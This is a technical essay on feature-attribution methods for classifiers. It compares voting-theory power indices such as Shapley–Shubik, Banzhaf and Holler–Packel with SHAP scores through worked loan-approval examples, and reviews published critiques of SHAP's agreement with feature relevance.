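For a linear model whose coefficients the user can see, Felsenthal and Machover have the better case, because conditions on a loan form have no political positions or preferred partners. Holler and Napel themselves call local monotonicity "an understandable concern" when there are only weights, a quota and independent votes. They object that real institutions rarely fit that description, but a points rule fits it exactly. Wherever C helps to guarantee approval without B, B could take C's place. An applicant who sees 20 points for B, 15 for C, and a chart of "importance" with C on top would reasonably suspect a bug.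 The same chart would be fine if it were titled as a count of minimal reasons.

Passing the test is only a weak reason to prefer an index, though, because the lender's own points also pass it and they are partly arbitrary. Kurz similarly objects that anyone who treats local monotonicity as decisive also has to take seriously the indices built by averaging over all the weights that reproduce a game. Holler and Napel cite Laruelle and Valenciano's finding that measures of mere *success*, meaning how often a voter agrees with the outcome, also pass the usual monotonicity tests.

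One compromise is to take a weighted average of the normalised Holler–Packel and Banzhaf scores. In the loan game, B's score reaches C's once Banzhaf has 5/11 of the weight, but other games need a larger share for Banzhaf. *The cost of getting local monotonicity* (2014) finds that the mixtures that satisfy local monotonicity in every game are closer to Banzhaf than to Holler–Packel, so using one means largely giving up on counting reasons.

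### Where Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf have to agree

For every size of set, B is critical in at least as many sufficient sets as C. If C is critical in a sufficient set without B, replacing C with B gives a set of the same size in which B is critical. If the set already includes B, then B is critical too, because removing B loses at least as many points as removing C. In the loan game, B is critical in one set of two conditions, three sets of three and one of four, while C is critical in no sets of two, two sets of three and one of four.

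Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf both count the sets of each size in which a player is critical, then add up the counts using positive weights that depend only on set size. If one player's count is at least as high as another's at every size, neither index ranks the first player below the second, and the two tie on one index only if they tie on the other. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers, 2017) states more generally that all indices that weight critical positions by size give the same order in this case, but that some pair of them will disagree if each player has the higher count at some size.

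In a weighted voting game we can compare any two players in this way, so Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf always rank the players in the same order. Freixas credits this theorem to Tomiyama, who proved it in 1987. Diffo Lambo and Moulen (2002), in *Ordinal equivalence of power notions in voting games*, extended it to *complete* games, some of which are not weighted. In a complete game, for any two players, one can always replace the other without turning a winning coalition into a losing one. Freixas, Marciniak and Pons (2012), in *On the ordinal equivalence of the Johnston, Banzhaf and Shapley power indices*, extended the result to a larger class and showed that Johnston's index gives the same order there too. In other classes, Johnston's index can rank players differently even though Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf still agree, as *A Three-Dimensional Voting System in Hong Kong* (2014) notes.

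For explanations, the theorem covers any classifier that adds up one term per feature and approves a case if the total reaches a cutoff. This includes logistic regression with a cutoff, and naive Bayes with two classes. Let $t_i(x_i)$ be the term for feature $i$ and $c$ the cutoff. If we fix the features in $S$ for an approved applicant $a$, the worst case is that every other feature takes the value with its lowest term. So $S$ is sufficient exactly when

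$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i \ge c - \sum_{i} \min_{x_i} t_i(x_i), \qquad \text{where } w_i = t_i(a_i) - \min_{x_i} t_i(x_i).$$

This is a weighted voting game. (For a refused applicant, the highest terms replace the lowest ones.) The choice between Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf therefore can't change the ranking of such a model's features for any applicant, only the size of the gaps between their scores.

The ranking follows the weights $w_i$, not the coefficients. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 5 and ranges from 0 to 1, and another has a coefficient of 1 and ranges from 0 to 10. An applicant with values of 1 and 8 has weights of 5 and 8, so under local monotonicity the second feature can't rank below the first, despite its smaller coefficient. A user who checks the scores against the raw coefficients may mistake this ranking for a violation of local monotonicity.

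The guarantee also requires a single cutoff. A linear model with three classes picks the class that scores higher than each of the other two, so a sufficient set of features has to pass two weighted tests. One feature may matter more for the first test and another for the second, in which case neither can always replace the other in a sufficient set.

### A twelve-feature rule on which they disagree

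Suppose a lender approves any applicant who has either $a$ and at least four of the five features $c_1, \ldots, c_5$, or $b$, $d$, $e$ and at least one of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. One applicant has all twelve features. Neither $a$ nor $b$ can replace the other, because each counts toward only one of the two routes to approval.

Put each of the other features into a set with probability $p$, as before. Let $C$ be the chance that the set has at least four of the $c$-features, and $G$ the chance that it has at least one $g$-feature:

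$$C = 5p^4 - 4p^5, \qquad G = 1 - (1-p)^3 = 3p - 3p^2 + p^3.$$

Feature $a$ is critical when enough $c$-features are in and the second route is incomplete. Feature $b$ is critical when $d$, $e$ and a $g$-feature are in and the first route is incomplete. So

$$f_a = C\,(1 - p^3 G), \qquad f_b = p^2 G\,(1 - pC).$$

Both expressions lose the same product, $p^3CG$, so it cancels when we subtract:

$$f_a - f_b = C - p^2 G = -3p^3 + 8p^4 - 5p^5 = p^3(1-p)(5p-3).$$

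The difference is negative when $p$ is below 3/5 and positive when it is above. Banzhaf uses $p = 1/2$, where the difference is 1/8 × 1/2 × (−1/2) = −1/32, so $b$ ranks higher. Shapley–Shubik averages the difference over all $p$, which gives −3/4 + 8/5 − 5/6 = 1/60, so $a$ ranks higher.

Counting by size shows the crossing directly.

| Size of sufficient set | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
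| Sets in which $a$ is critical, minus sets in which $b$ is | −3 | −16 | −33 | −30 | −5 | +12 | +9 | +2 |

Feature $b$ is critical in 64 more sets than $a$, so the Banzhaf index, which counts all such sets equally, ranks $b$ higher. Shapley–Shubik gives a critical position in a set of eleven 42 times as much weight as one in a set of six, because a feature belongs to far fewer sets of eleven. With this weighting, $a$'s small lead among the large sets is enough to rank it above $b$.

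Crossings like this can occur under ordinary voting rules. Powers considers a legislature with chambers of 101 and 150 members, where a bill needs a majority in each. A member of the larger chamber is critical in more coalitions of the two smallest winning sizes, 127 and 128, while a member of the smaller chamber is critical in more of the larger coalitions.

The other indices split as well.

| | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Holler–Packel, count | Deegan–Packel, raw | Responsibility |
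|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.155 | 0.167 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Each $c$-feature | 0.079 | 0.111 | 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| $b$, $d$ and $e$, each | 0.138 | 0.198 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Each $g$-feature | 0.013 | 0.028 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel rank $a$ above $b$ because $a$ belongs to five minimal sets, one for each $c$-feature that can be left out, while $b$ belongs to only three. Responsibility ranks $b$ above $a$ because the minimal sets containing $b$ have four members instead of five.

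The order of $a$ and $b$ is not worth much argument, because it depends on whether we imagine more or less than 60% of the other facts as already fixed, and the lender's rule doesn't determine which. The second row is more worrying because both minimal-set indices rank each $c$-feature above $b$, even though the first route still works if any one $c$-feature is missing and the second route requires $b$. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf both rank $b$ well above each $c$-feature.

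### Two hard cases from the explainability literature

Létoffé and colleagues give two lists of minimal sufficient sets for which they think a feature score is plainly wrong. The first list, meant as a counterexample to Holler–Packel, is {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Features 2 to 5 each belong to two sets and feature 1 belongs to only one, so Holler–Packel ranks feature 1 below them, even though feature 1 alone is enough to determine the decision.

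Holler–Packel can violate local monotonicity, which requires that a feature worth more points never rank below one worth fewer. For example, a points rule might have a threshold of 9, with feature 1 worth 9 points, features 2 to 5 worth 2 each, and features 6 and 7 worth 1 each. The minimal sets of features that reach the threshold are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Holler–Packel ranks each 2-point feature above feature 1 because each 2-point feature is in two of these sets and feature 1 is in only one.

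The second list is meant to show a problem with the responsibility index, which scores a feature by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains it. The list consists of {1,8} and ten sets that combine feature 2 with two of the features 3 to 7. (The printed list has {2,5,6} twice; the last set should be {2,6,7}.) Features 1 and 8 each score 1/2, while feature 2 scores only 1/3. Létoffé and colleagues think feature 2 is clearly more important because it is in ten of the eleven sets.

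| | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Holler–Packel, count | Deegan–Packel, raw | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First list** | | | | | |
| Feature 1 | 0.810 | 0.953 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 2 to 5, each | 0.043 | 0.047 | 2 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Features 6 and 7, each | 0.010 | 0.016 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **Second list** | | | | | |
| Features 1 and 8, each | 0.190 | 0.297 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Feature 2 | 0.357 | 0.609 | 10 | 10/3 | 1/3 |
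| Features 3 to 7, each | 0.052 | 0.094 | 4 | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The second case is less clear-cut than the first, since feature 2 can't replace feature 1 beside feature 8. Feature 2's chance of being critical minus feature 1's is the chance that at least two of features 3 to 7 are in the set, minus $p$. Feature 1 is therefore more likely to be critical only when $p$ is below about 0.13. Responsibility gives the ranking that would be right if almost nothing else were fixed, because then only the shortest sets have a realistic chance of being completed. That might suit someone who wants to guarantee the decision by fixing as few features as possible, but it is a strange basis for a general score.

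Deegan–Packel puts the expected feature first on both lists, and Létoffé and colleagues say it is harder to find simple cases where that index clearly fails. Such a case is still not very hard to make, perhaps by extending the first list so that any one of six features, instead of two, can complete features 2 to 5. Feature 2 is then in six sets of five features, which gives it 6/5 of a point, while feature 1 still has 1. But feature 1 still guarantees the decision alone, and its Shapley–Shubik score is 0.80 against 0.05 for feature 2. Dividing each point by the size of the set therefore doesn't prevent the Holler–Packel problem when there are enough near-identical sets.

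The second list already shows a milder version of this. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf rank feature 1 above each of features 3 to 7, but Deegan–Packel gives each of those five more than twice the score of feature 1. This is because Deegan–Packel treats the ten sets as ten separate reasons, although they are close to being one reason, "feature 2 and any two of features 3 to 7".

### Copying a feature

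Near-identical sets are common in practice because datasets often record almost the same fact in several columns. We can test their effect by copying a feature and checking how the other features' credit changes. If a model requires both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to approve an applicant, every index gives each feature half the credit. If we then replace $x_2$ with "$x_2$ or $x_2'$", where $x_2'$ is a copy, the minimal sufficient sets for an applicant with all three features are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2'\}$. This is the same game as the bank that requires proof of identity and either a payslip or a tax return.

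| Share of $x_1$ | No copy | One copy | Two copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Holler–Packel, normalised | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two columns match a known example from voting theory. Holler and Napel describe three voters with 55%, 35% and 10% of the votes and a quota of 70%, where the first two share all the power equally. If the split changes to 50%, 25% and 25%, the largest voter gains power despite losing votes. Its share rises from 1/2 to 3/5 on the normalised Banzhaf index and to 2/3 on Shapley–Shubik. (The other two then have 1/6 each on Shapley–Shubik, not the 1/3 printed in the paper.) Holler and Napel use this *paradox of redistribution* to argue that other indices besides theirs also behave oddly. Machover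 replies that only a naïve observer would find the result odd, and that any decent measure should behave this way. He seems right in this case, because the largest voter was one of two whose consent was necessary and is now the only one.

The constant 0.50 in the last two rows is the largest share either index can give a feature without giving it all the credit. If a feature is a minimal sufficient set by itself, it belongs to no other minimal set, so if there is another, at least half of the credit goes to other features. If it isn't, every minimal set that contains it has at least one other member, which gets equal credit from that set. Kurz reports a theorem of this kind for several indices in games with many players, and contrasts it with Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, which can give the strongest player practically any share above one half. He asks which pattern people would find in real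 voting bodies. In a model, we can check the features directly. With nine copies, every sufficient set contains $x_1$ and no particular copy is necessary, but a score of 0.50 for $x_1$ doesn't show how lopsided that is.

Whether the share of $x_1$ should rise depends on what the copy is. The bank's applicant has a spare proof of income but no spare proof of identity, so a user who asks what the approval depends on would want the share of $x_1$ to rise. But if $x_2$ and $x_2'$ are the same salary in two columns of a database, the new model makes the same decision as the old one about every real person, and the user would want the share of $x_1$ to stay the same. Under Shapley–Shubik, however, a developer could cut the total credit for salary from 1/2 to 1/3 by adding the second column.

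The stability of the minimal-set indices depends on the example, so this case alone is not a strong argument for them. The stability disappears if we add a third feature that is enough for approval by itself, so that the rule is "$x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$", and copy $x_2$ again.

| Share of $x_3$ | Before copying $x_2$ | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.60 | 0.50 |
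| Deegan–Packel | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Holler–Packel, normalised | 0.33 | 0.20 |

$x_3$ loses credit on all four indices, and now it loses the most on the two minimal-set indices, because the copy adds another reason to the list while $x_3$ still has only one. The total for the two salary columns rises from 0.25 to 0.33 on Deegan–Packel and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Holler–Packel, but happens to stay the same on Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf. So none of the four indices is safe against copies in general, and a developer who knows which index an auditor uses could choose what to duplicate accordingly.

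The better remedy is to treat columns that record the same fact as one player before computing the indices. All four indices then give their original scores in both examples. This requires knowledge of the data that the model doesn't contain, and it doesn't settle how to treat columns that only partly overlap, such as salary and bank balance.

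## How the choice of game changes the scores

The earlier comparisons applied different indices to the sufficiency game, whereas this section applies one index, the Shapley value, to different games. In the sufficiency game, the Shapley value is called the Shapley–Shubik index. In the expected-value game, it produces SHAP scores, named after Lundberg and Lee's 2017 software, which is probably the best-known tool for scoring features.

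### The loan rule in the expected-value game

A set $S$ of features is worth the model's average output over the inputs that share those features' values with the case $a$:

$$v_e(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(x) \mid x_i = a_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big].$$

With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, this average is the chance of approval. It depends on who applies, whereas the sufficiency game does not. Suppose half of all applicants meet each of the five conditions, independently of the others. The 32 combinations are then equally likely, and 13 of them lead to approval.

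| Conditions known to be met | Sufficiency game | Expected-value game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13/32 |
| B | 0 | 9/16 |
| A | 0 | 3/4 |
| A and C | 0 | 7/8 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

A and C together, one point short of guaranteeing approval, are now worth 7/8, because the lender refuses an applicant who has both only if B, D and E all fail. The empty set is worth 13/32 instead of zero. The Shapley value uses only differences between worths, so the scores add up to the worth of the full set minus that of the empty set, 1 − 13/32 = 19/32.

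| | Shapley–Shubik | SHAP | SHAP, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.272 | 0.458 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.168 |
| C, D and E, each | 0.117 | 0.074 | 0.125 |
| Total | 1 | 0.594 | 1 |

B loses half its score, while C loses only about a third. Owen's polynomials explain why. Let each condition arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, so that at time $t$ each of the others has arrived with probability $t$. Those that have arrived count as met, and the rest still have an even chance, so each of the others is met with probability $(1+t)/2$. B's arrival matters only if B is critical and would otherwise have failed, which halves its contribution. Averaging over $t$ gives

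$$\int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2} f_B\!\left(\tfrac{1+t}{2}\right) dt = \int_{1/2}^1 f_B(p)\,dp = \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

For this applicant, the SHAP score is the upper half of the integral that gives Shapley–Shubik. The lower half is left out because unknown conditions are already met half the time. B is as likely to be critical at $p$ as at $1-p$, so it loses exactly half its score. C needs more of the other conditions to be met than B does, and it is most likely to be critical when $p$ is about 0.6, so it loses less than half.

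If applicants have a chance $q$ of meeting each condition, the lower limit of the integral becomes $q$. SHAP scores therefore approach Shapley–Shubik as $q$ approaches 0. When $q = 0.9$, the scores total only 0.037, because approval was nearly certain before this applicant's features were known.

Unequal frequencies can also change the ranking. Suppose nine applicants in ten meet B and half meet each of the others. B's SHAP score falls to 0.020 and C's to 0.061, so C now ranks above B although it carries fewer points. Most applicants meet B, so learning that this one does adds little information. The lender's rule, the applicant and the Shapley–Shubik scores have not changed. The local monotonicity of Shapley–Shubik therefore depends on the game as well as the index.

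### Credit for an irrelevant feature

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began a long criticism of SHAP with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They object that SHAP scores can disagree with relevance, even when there are only two features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

A lender approves anyone who has a guarantor ($x_2 = 1$) or no other debts ($x_1 = 0$). An applicant with debts and a guarantor gets the loan. The guarantor is enough to ensure approval and the debts do nothing to ensure it, so the Shapley–Shubik scores are 1 for the guarantor and 0 for the debts.

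If all four combinations are equally likely, the chance of approval is 3/4. Learning about the debts first lowers it to 1/2, and the guarantor then raises it to 1. In the other order, the guarantor raises it from 3/4 to 1 and the debts change nothing. The SHAP scores are the averages over the two orders:

$$\text{debts: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\tfrac{1}{4} + 0\right) = -\tfrac{1}{8}, \qquad \text{guarantor: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{3}{8}.$$

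The guarantor still ranks first here, but an irrelevant feature can have the largest SHAP score in absolute value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023; revised in *Communications of the ACM*, 2024) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0 and the only minimal sufficient set is $\{2,3,4\}$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_1$ has a SHAP score of 0.172, while the other three features have −0.120 each.

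They then went through every non-constant yes-or-no function of four such features, 65,534 in all, with 16 cases for each.

| Disagreement with relevance | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in absolute value | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
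| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The first column looks much worse than the second because it counts a function if even one of its 16 cases is bad. The percentages don't estimate how often the problem arises in practice, since most of the functions are arbitrary truth tables that nobody would train a model to compute. But the disagreements also occur in larger models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

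### A relevant feature with a score of zero

SHAP scores can be zero for the feature that determines the class and nonzero for irrelevant features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with a three-feature classifier. If $x_1 = 1$, the class is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the class is 0 except for two inputs, one with $x_2 = 0$ in class 4 and one with $x_2 = 1$ in class 7. For the input (1, 1, 2), $x_1 = 1$ guarantees class 1, so the other two features are irrelevant. But the SHAP scores are 0 for $x_1$, 1/12 for $x_2$ and −1/2 for $x_3$.

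That zero depends on what the classes are called. Replace the labels 4 and 7 by $a$ and $b$ and work through the same averages, and the score of $x_1$ becomes

$$\frac{18 - a - 2b}{36}.$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 7$ this is 0. If the two labels are swapped, it becomes 1/12, and the score of $x_2$ goes from 1/12 to −1/12. If the numbers are only names for categories, their average is meaningless, and so are these scores. A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that it should be used to explain the model's probability for one class, not arbitrary class numbers.

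That answer doesn't cover the 11.90% of two-class functions in the table, or models that output real numbers. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a small regression tree that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. For the input (1, 1), $x_1$ fixes the output and $x_2$ is irrelevant, but $x_1$ has a SHAP score of 0 and $x_2$ has a score of 1/4.

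Here the zero comes from cancellation. With nothing else known, $x_1 = 1$ raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. Once $x_2$ is known, it lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. The two effects are equal and opposite, so they average to nothing. (The example needs a tolerance below 1/2 for treating outputs as the same. At exactly 1/2, the paper's setting, 3/2 would count as equal to 1 and $x_2$ would be relevant as well.)

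The problem can also occur with a continuous model, as another example in the 2026 paper shows. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) contains general constructions in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one has the largest absolute score.

### What can be said for SHAP

In these papers, a score is "misleading" if it disagrees with relevance. The proofs therefore show that relevance and SHAP measure different things. Whether this is a flaw in SHAP depends on what the reader wanted to learn from the scores.

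The applicant with debts may want to know that the debts counted against them. Applicants with debts have an approval rate of 1/2, compared with 3/4 overall, and the score of −1/8 correctly reflects this. The Shapley–Shubik score of 0 does not show it. An applicant who reads that 0 as "my debts don't matter" will not expect the lender to refuse their next application if the guarantor withdraws.

In the four-feature example, too, $x_1 = 0$ doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, so its positive score is correct. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this defence and reject it because $x_1$ plays no part in either fixing the output at 0 or changing it. That is true under their definitions, but if $x_1$ had been 1, the output would have been 0 whatever the other features were. The other three features matter only because $x_1 = 0$, so it seems odd to call $x_1$ "absolutely unimportant",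 as they call irrelevant features in general.

SHAP also satisfies the null player axiom. In the expected-value game, adding the applicant's debts to the empty set lowers the set's worth, so the debts aren't a null player there. Biradar and colleagues report that SHAP fails their null feature axiom, but they define a null feature as one that belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The two axioms serve the same purpose but apply to different games.

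Cancellation is harder to defend. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed this use of the Shapley value in 2010, wrote that its axioms ensure that any effect a feature might have on the output shows up in its score. The regression tree is a counterexample, because its first feature moves the average by 1/4 in either order, but the two changes cancel and its score is zero. This can mislead anyone who uses SHAP to decide which features to ignore, even if they care only about averages and not about guarantees. In the sufficiency game nothing can cancel, because fixing another feature never destroys a guarantee.

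Another defence rests on SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who concede SHAP's limitations but cite its "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They reply, rightly, that popularity can't establish rigour. They also say that the main conclusions of studies built on SHAP need reassessing, but this goes too far, because a study that used SHAP to find out what moves a model's average output isn't wrong just because the same features don't guarantee any particular output.

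### Inputs that never occur

One weakness of requiring a guarantee is that the sufficiency game assigns a value of 0 to a set of features that determines the decision for 999 of 1,000 inputs, even if the one exception never occurs. SHAP has an advantage here only if its averages leave out impossible inputs, and not all versions do this.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) compare two averages in *Beyond Shapley Values*. The *conditional* average, which they identify with SHAP's original formulation, covers the inputs likely to occur given the fixed values. The other, often called the *interventional* average, keeps the fixed values and draws the remaining features from the population as if they were unrelated to the fixed ones. The two agree when features are independent. Most of the critics' examples assume independence, so switching averages doesn't answer them.

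When features are related, the choice of game matters a lot. Suppose everyone with debts who applies to the first lender has a guarantor, and the other three combinations of debts and guarantor are equally common. The lender then approves every real applicant. A second lender looks only at $x_2$, but $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and each value is equally common. The applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ in both cases.

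| Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | 0 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Interventional average | −1/6 and 1/6 | 0 and 1/2 |
| Sufficiency over all inputs | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Sufficiency over possible inputs | nothing to explain | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The interventional scores for the first lender come entirely from an applicant who doesn't exist, one with debts and no guarantor. The conditional scores avoid this, but for the second lender they credit a feature the model never uses. Restricting the sufficiency game to possible inputs brings the same trade-off. Whether to allow impossible inputs is therefore a separate choice that arises in both games, so the objection to them isn't really an argument for SHAP over sufficiency. An auditor checking the lender's code would want the unused feature to score zero, whereas someone studying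 who gets loans might not mind.

A third option is to compare the case with one reference input instead of an average. Létoffé and colleagues show in an appendix that the scores can still disagree with relevance. Their example model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. For the case (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the relevant $x_1$ scores 0 and the irrelevant $x_2$ scores 1.

Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the choice of game is the most important decision in feature attribution, and that no rule for dividing the worth can correct a badly chosen game. Marques-Silva and Huang, who called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" in 2023, moved towards this view a year later, when they and Létoffé blamed only the game. The view is mostly right, but Il Idrissi and colleagues overstate it. In one of their own examples, the output is $X_1 + X_2$, and a third feature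 doesn't affect the output but is correlated with $X_1$. The Shapley value gives the third feature a share of $\rho^2/4$ of the output's variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation, while a different division rule applied to the same game gives it nothing.

### Scoring agreement, then guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues repair SHAP in two steps. The first replaces the model's output with 1 if the decision matches the one to explain and 0 if it doesn't:

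$$v_s(S) = \Pr\big[\kappa(x) = \kappa(a) \mid x_i = a_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big].$$

Class labels no longer matter, because the only outcomes are "same" and "different". In the classifier with classes 4 and 7, fixing $x_1$ now raises the chance of agreement from 1/2 to 1 whatever order the features are fixed in, so $x_1$ scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0.

One experiment compared the standard SHAP tool with an agreement-based version on every case of six small decision trees with more than two classes. The standard tool gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 43 of the 112 cases, while the agreement-based version never did.

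The choice of game matters less for yes-or-no models than for those trees. When such a model outputs yes, agreement with the decision is the same as the model's output, so the applicant with debts and a guarantor still has scores of −1/8 and 3/8. When it outputs no, the scores only change sign. In the four-feature example, $x_1$ goes from 0.172 to −0.172 and is still the largest in absolute value.

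The second step rounds every chance of agreement below 1 down to 0. The result is the sufficiency game, in which Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf both assign zero to the irrelevant features and to no others. The rounding discards all information about near-guarantees. For example, for the loan applicant who meets every condition, A and C drop from 7/8 to 0.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Létoffé and colleagues put these corrected scores into practice for complex models with a tool called nuSHAP. Checking a guarantee over all inputs is too hard for such models, so nuSHAP checks it over a sample, such as the training data. A set of features then counts as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features gets the same decision.

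This also avoids impossible inputs, since they never appear in the training data, but it can credit features that the model ignores. Suppose the data record income to the cent and no two applicants have the same income. Fixing an applicant's income then leaves only that applicant in the sample, so income alone counts as a sufficient set even if the model doesn't use it. The scores still agree with relevance in the sample, but this can be very different from relevance in the model.

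### Partial credit for ruling out changes

Huang and colleagues recover some of the lost information without going back to averages over all inputs. Their *AxFi* scores start from the minimal changing sets. For each such set $Y$, let $w_Y$ be the number of *adversarial examples* it covers, meaning inputs that differ from the case in exactly the features of $Y$ and get a different decision. Fixing any one member of $Y$ rules all of them out. If $K$ is the collection of minimal changing sets, a set $S$ of fixed features is worth

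$$v_r(S) = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{Y \in K,\; S \cap Y \neq \emptyset} w_Y.$$

A sufficient set shares a feature with every minimal changing set, so it has the highest possible worth. Other sets get credit for the examples they rule out. For the loan applicant who meets every condition, the set AC shares a feature with six of the seven minimal changing sets, all except BDE.

Both indices have simple closed forms in this game because it is a sum of separate games, one for each $Y$. Add the features in random order, and the first member of $Y$ to arrive earns the whole of $w_Y$. Each member is equally likely to be first, so its Shapley value is $w_Y/|Y|$. For Banzhaf, a member earns $w_Y$ only if a random set contains none of the other $|Y|-1$ members, which has probability $1/2^{|Y|-1}$. With $K_i$ for the minimal changing sets that contain feature $i$, the scores are

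$$\text{Shapley: } \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{Y \in K_i} \frac{w_Y}{|Y|}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{Y \in K_i} \frac{w_Y}{2^{|Y|-1}}.$$

When every weight is 1, the Shapley formula is the Deegan–Packel index with minimal changing sets in place of minimal sufficient sets. Only the game has changed, since the index is still the Shapley value.

The loan rule needs no such adjustment. A yes-or-no condition has only one other value, so each minimal changing set covers exactly one adversarial example and every weight is already 1. B belongs to one minimal changing set of two conditions and three sets of three, so its score is (1/2 + 3 × 1/3)/7 = 3/14.

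| Shapley value of the | A | B | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency game (Shapley–Shubik) | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 |
| Expected-value game (SHAP) | 0.272 | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| Reason-counting game (Deegan–Packel) | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| AxFi game (Deegan–Packel on changing sets) | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.167 |

B ranks above C again in the last row, but only because the bar happens to be 51 points. If the lender lowers it to 50, a set of conditions can change the decision only if it totals at least 51. The minimal changing sets are then AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE, which were the minimal sufficient sets before. B's AxFi score drops to 0.150 and C's rises to 0.183.

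When features can take more than two values, the weights start to affect the scores. Huang and colleagues give an example with three features in which any two are enough to guarantee the decision, so all four power indices score the features equally. The minimal changing sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} cover one, four and two adversarial examples, and the Shapley version of AxFi gives the features 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Some of this difference is informative, because only one of the two ways of changing features 1 and 2 together alters the decision, while all four ways of changing 1 and 3 do. But some of it arises because features 1 and 3 have three possible values and feature 2 has only two. Recording a feature in finer categories can therefore raise its score without any change in how the model treats people. Huang and colleagues' software limits this effect by using the share of inputs that alter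 the decision instead of their number.

Weights can also rank features in a strange order. In another of their examples, the minimal changing sets are {1}, with one adversarial example, and {2,3}, with five. Feature 1 can change the decision alone and belongs to both minimal sufficient sets, {1,2} and {1,3}. Feature 2 belongs to only one of those sufficient sets and can't change the decision without feature 3, yet it scores 5/4 and feature 1 scores 1/2.

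## Shapley and Banzhaf values for models that output a number

A lender that approves an application also has to decide how much to lend. Suppose its model sets a credit limit by adding 8,000 euros for a steady job, 4,000 for collateral, and another 12,000 if the applicant has both and a guarantor. An applicant with all three gets 24,000.

We can turn this into a game by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant who has none of the three features. The value of a set of features is the limit for someone with only those features, minus the reference applicant's limit, which is zero here. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) call this the *feature effect game* in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. The job alone is worth €8,000, the job and collateral together €12,000, and all three features €24,000.

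The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas work unchanged when worths are in euros instead of zeros and ones, because a feature's contribution to a set is still the difference between two worths. The guarantor adds 12 to the set of job and collateral and nothing to the other three sets it could join, so its Banzhaf value is 12/4 = 3. It comes last, after job and collateral, in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 12/3 = 4.

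Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel don't carry over in this way. Their formulas require a list of minimal winning coalitions. When a model outputs a credit limit, a set of features can't be classed as winning or losing until someone decides which limits count as the same.

### Drawing a line through the output

Huang and colleagues do this with a tolerance $\delta$. Two outputs of a model $\rho$ count as similar if

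$$|\rho(x) - \rho(a)| \le \delta,$$

where $a$ is the case to explain, and a sufficient set now has to keep the output similar instead of keeping the decision the same. All four indices then apply as before. In the credit example, their normalised versions agree with one another at every tolerance, but the scores depend heavily on where the line falls.

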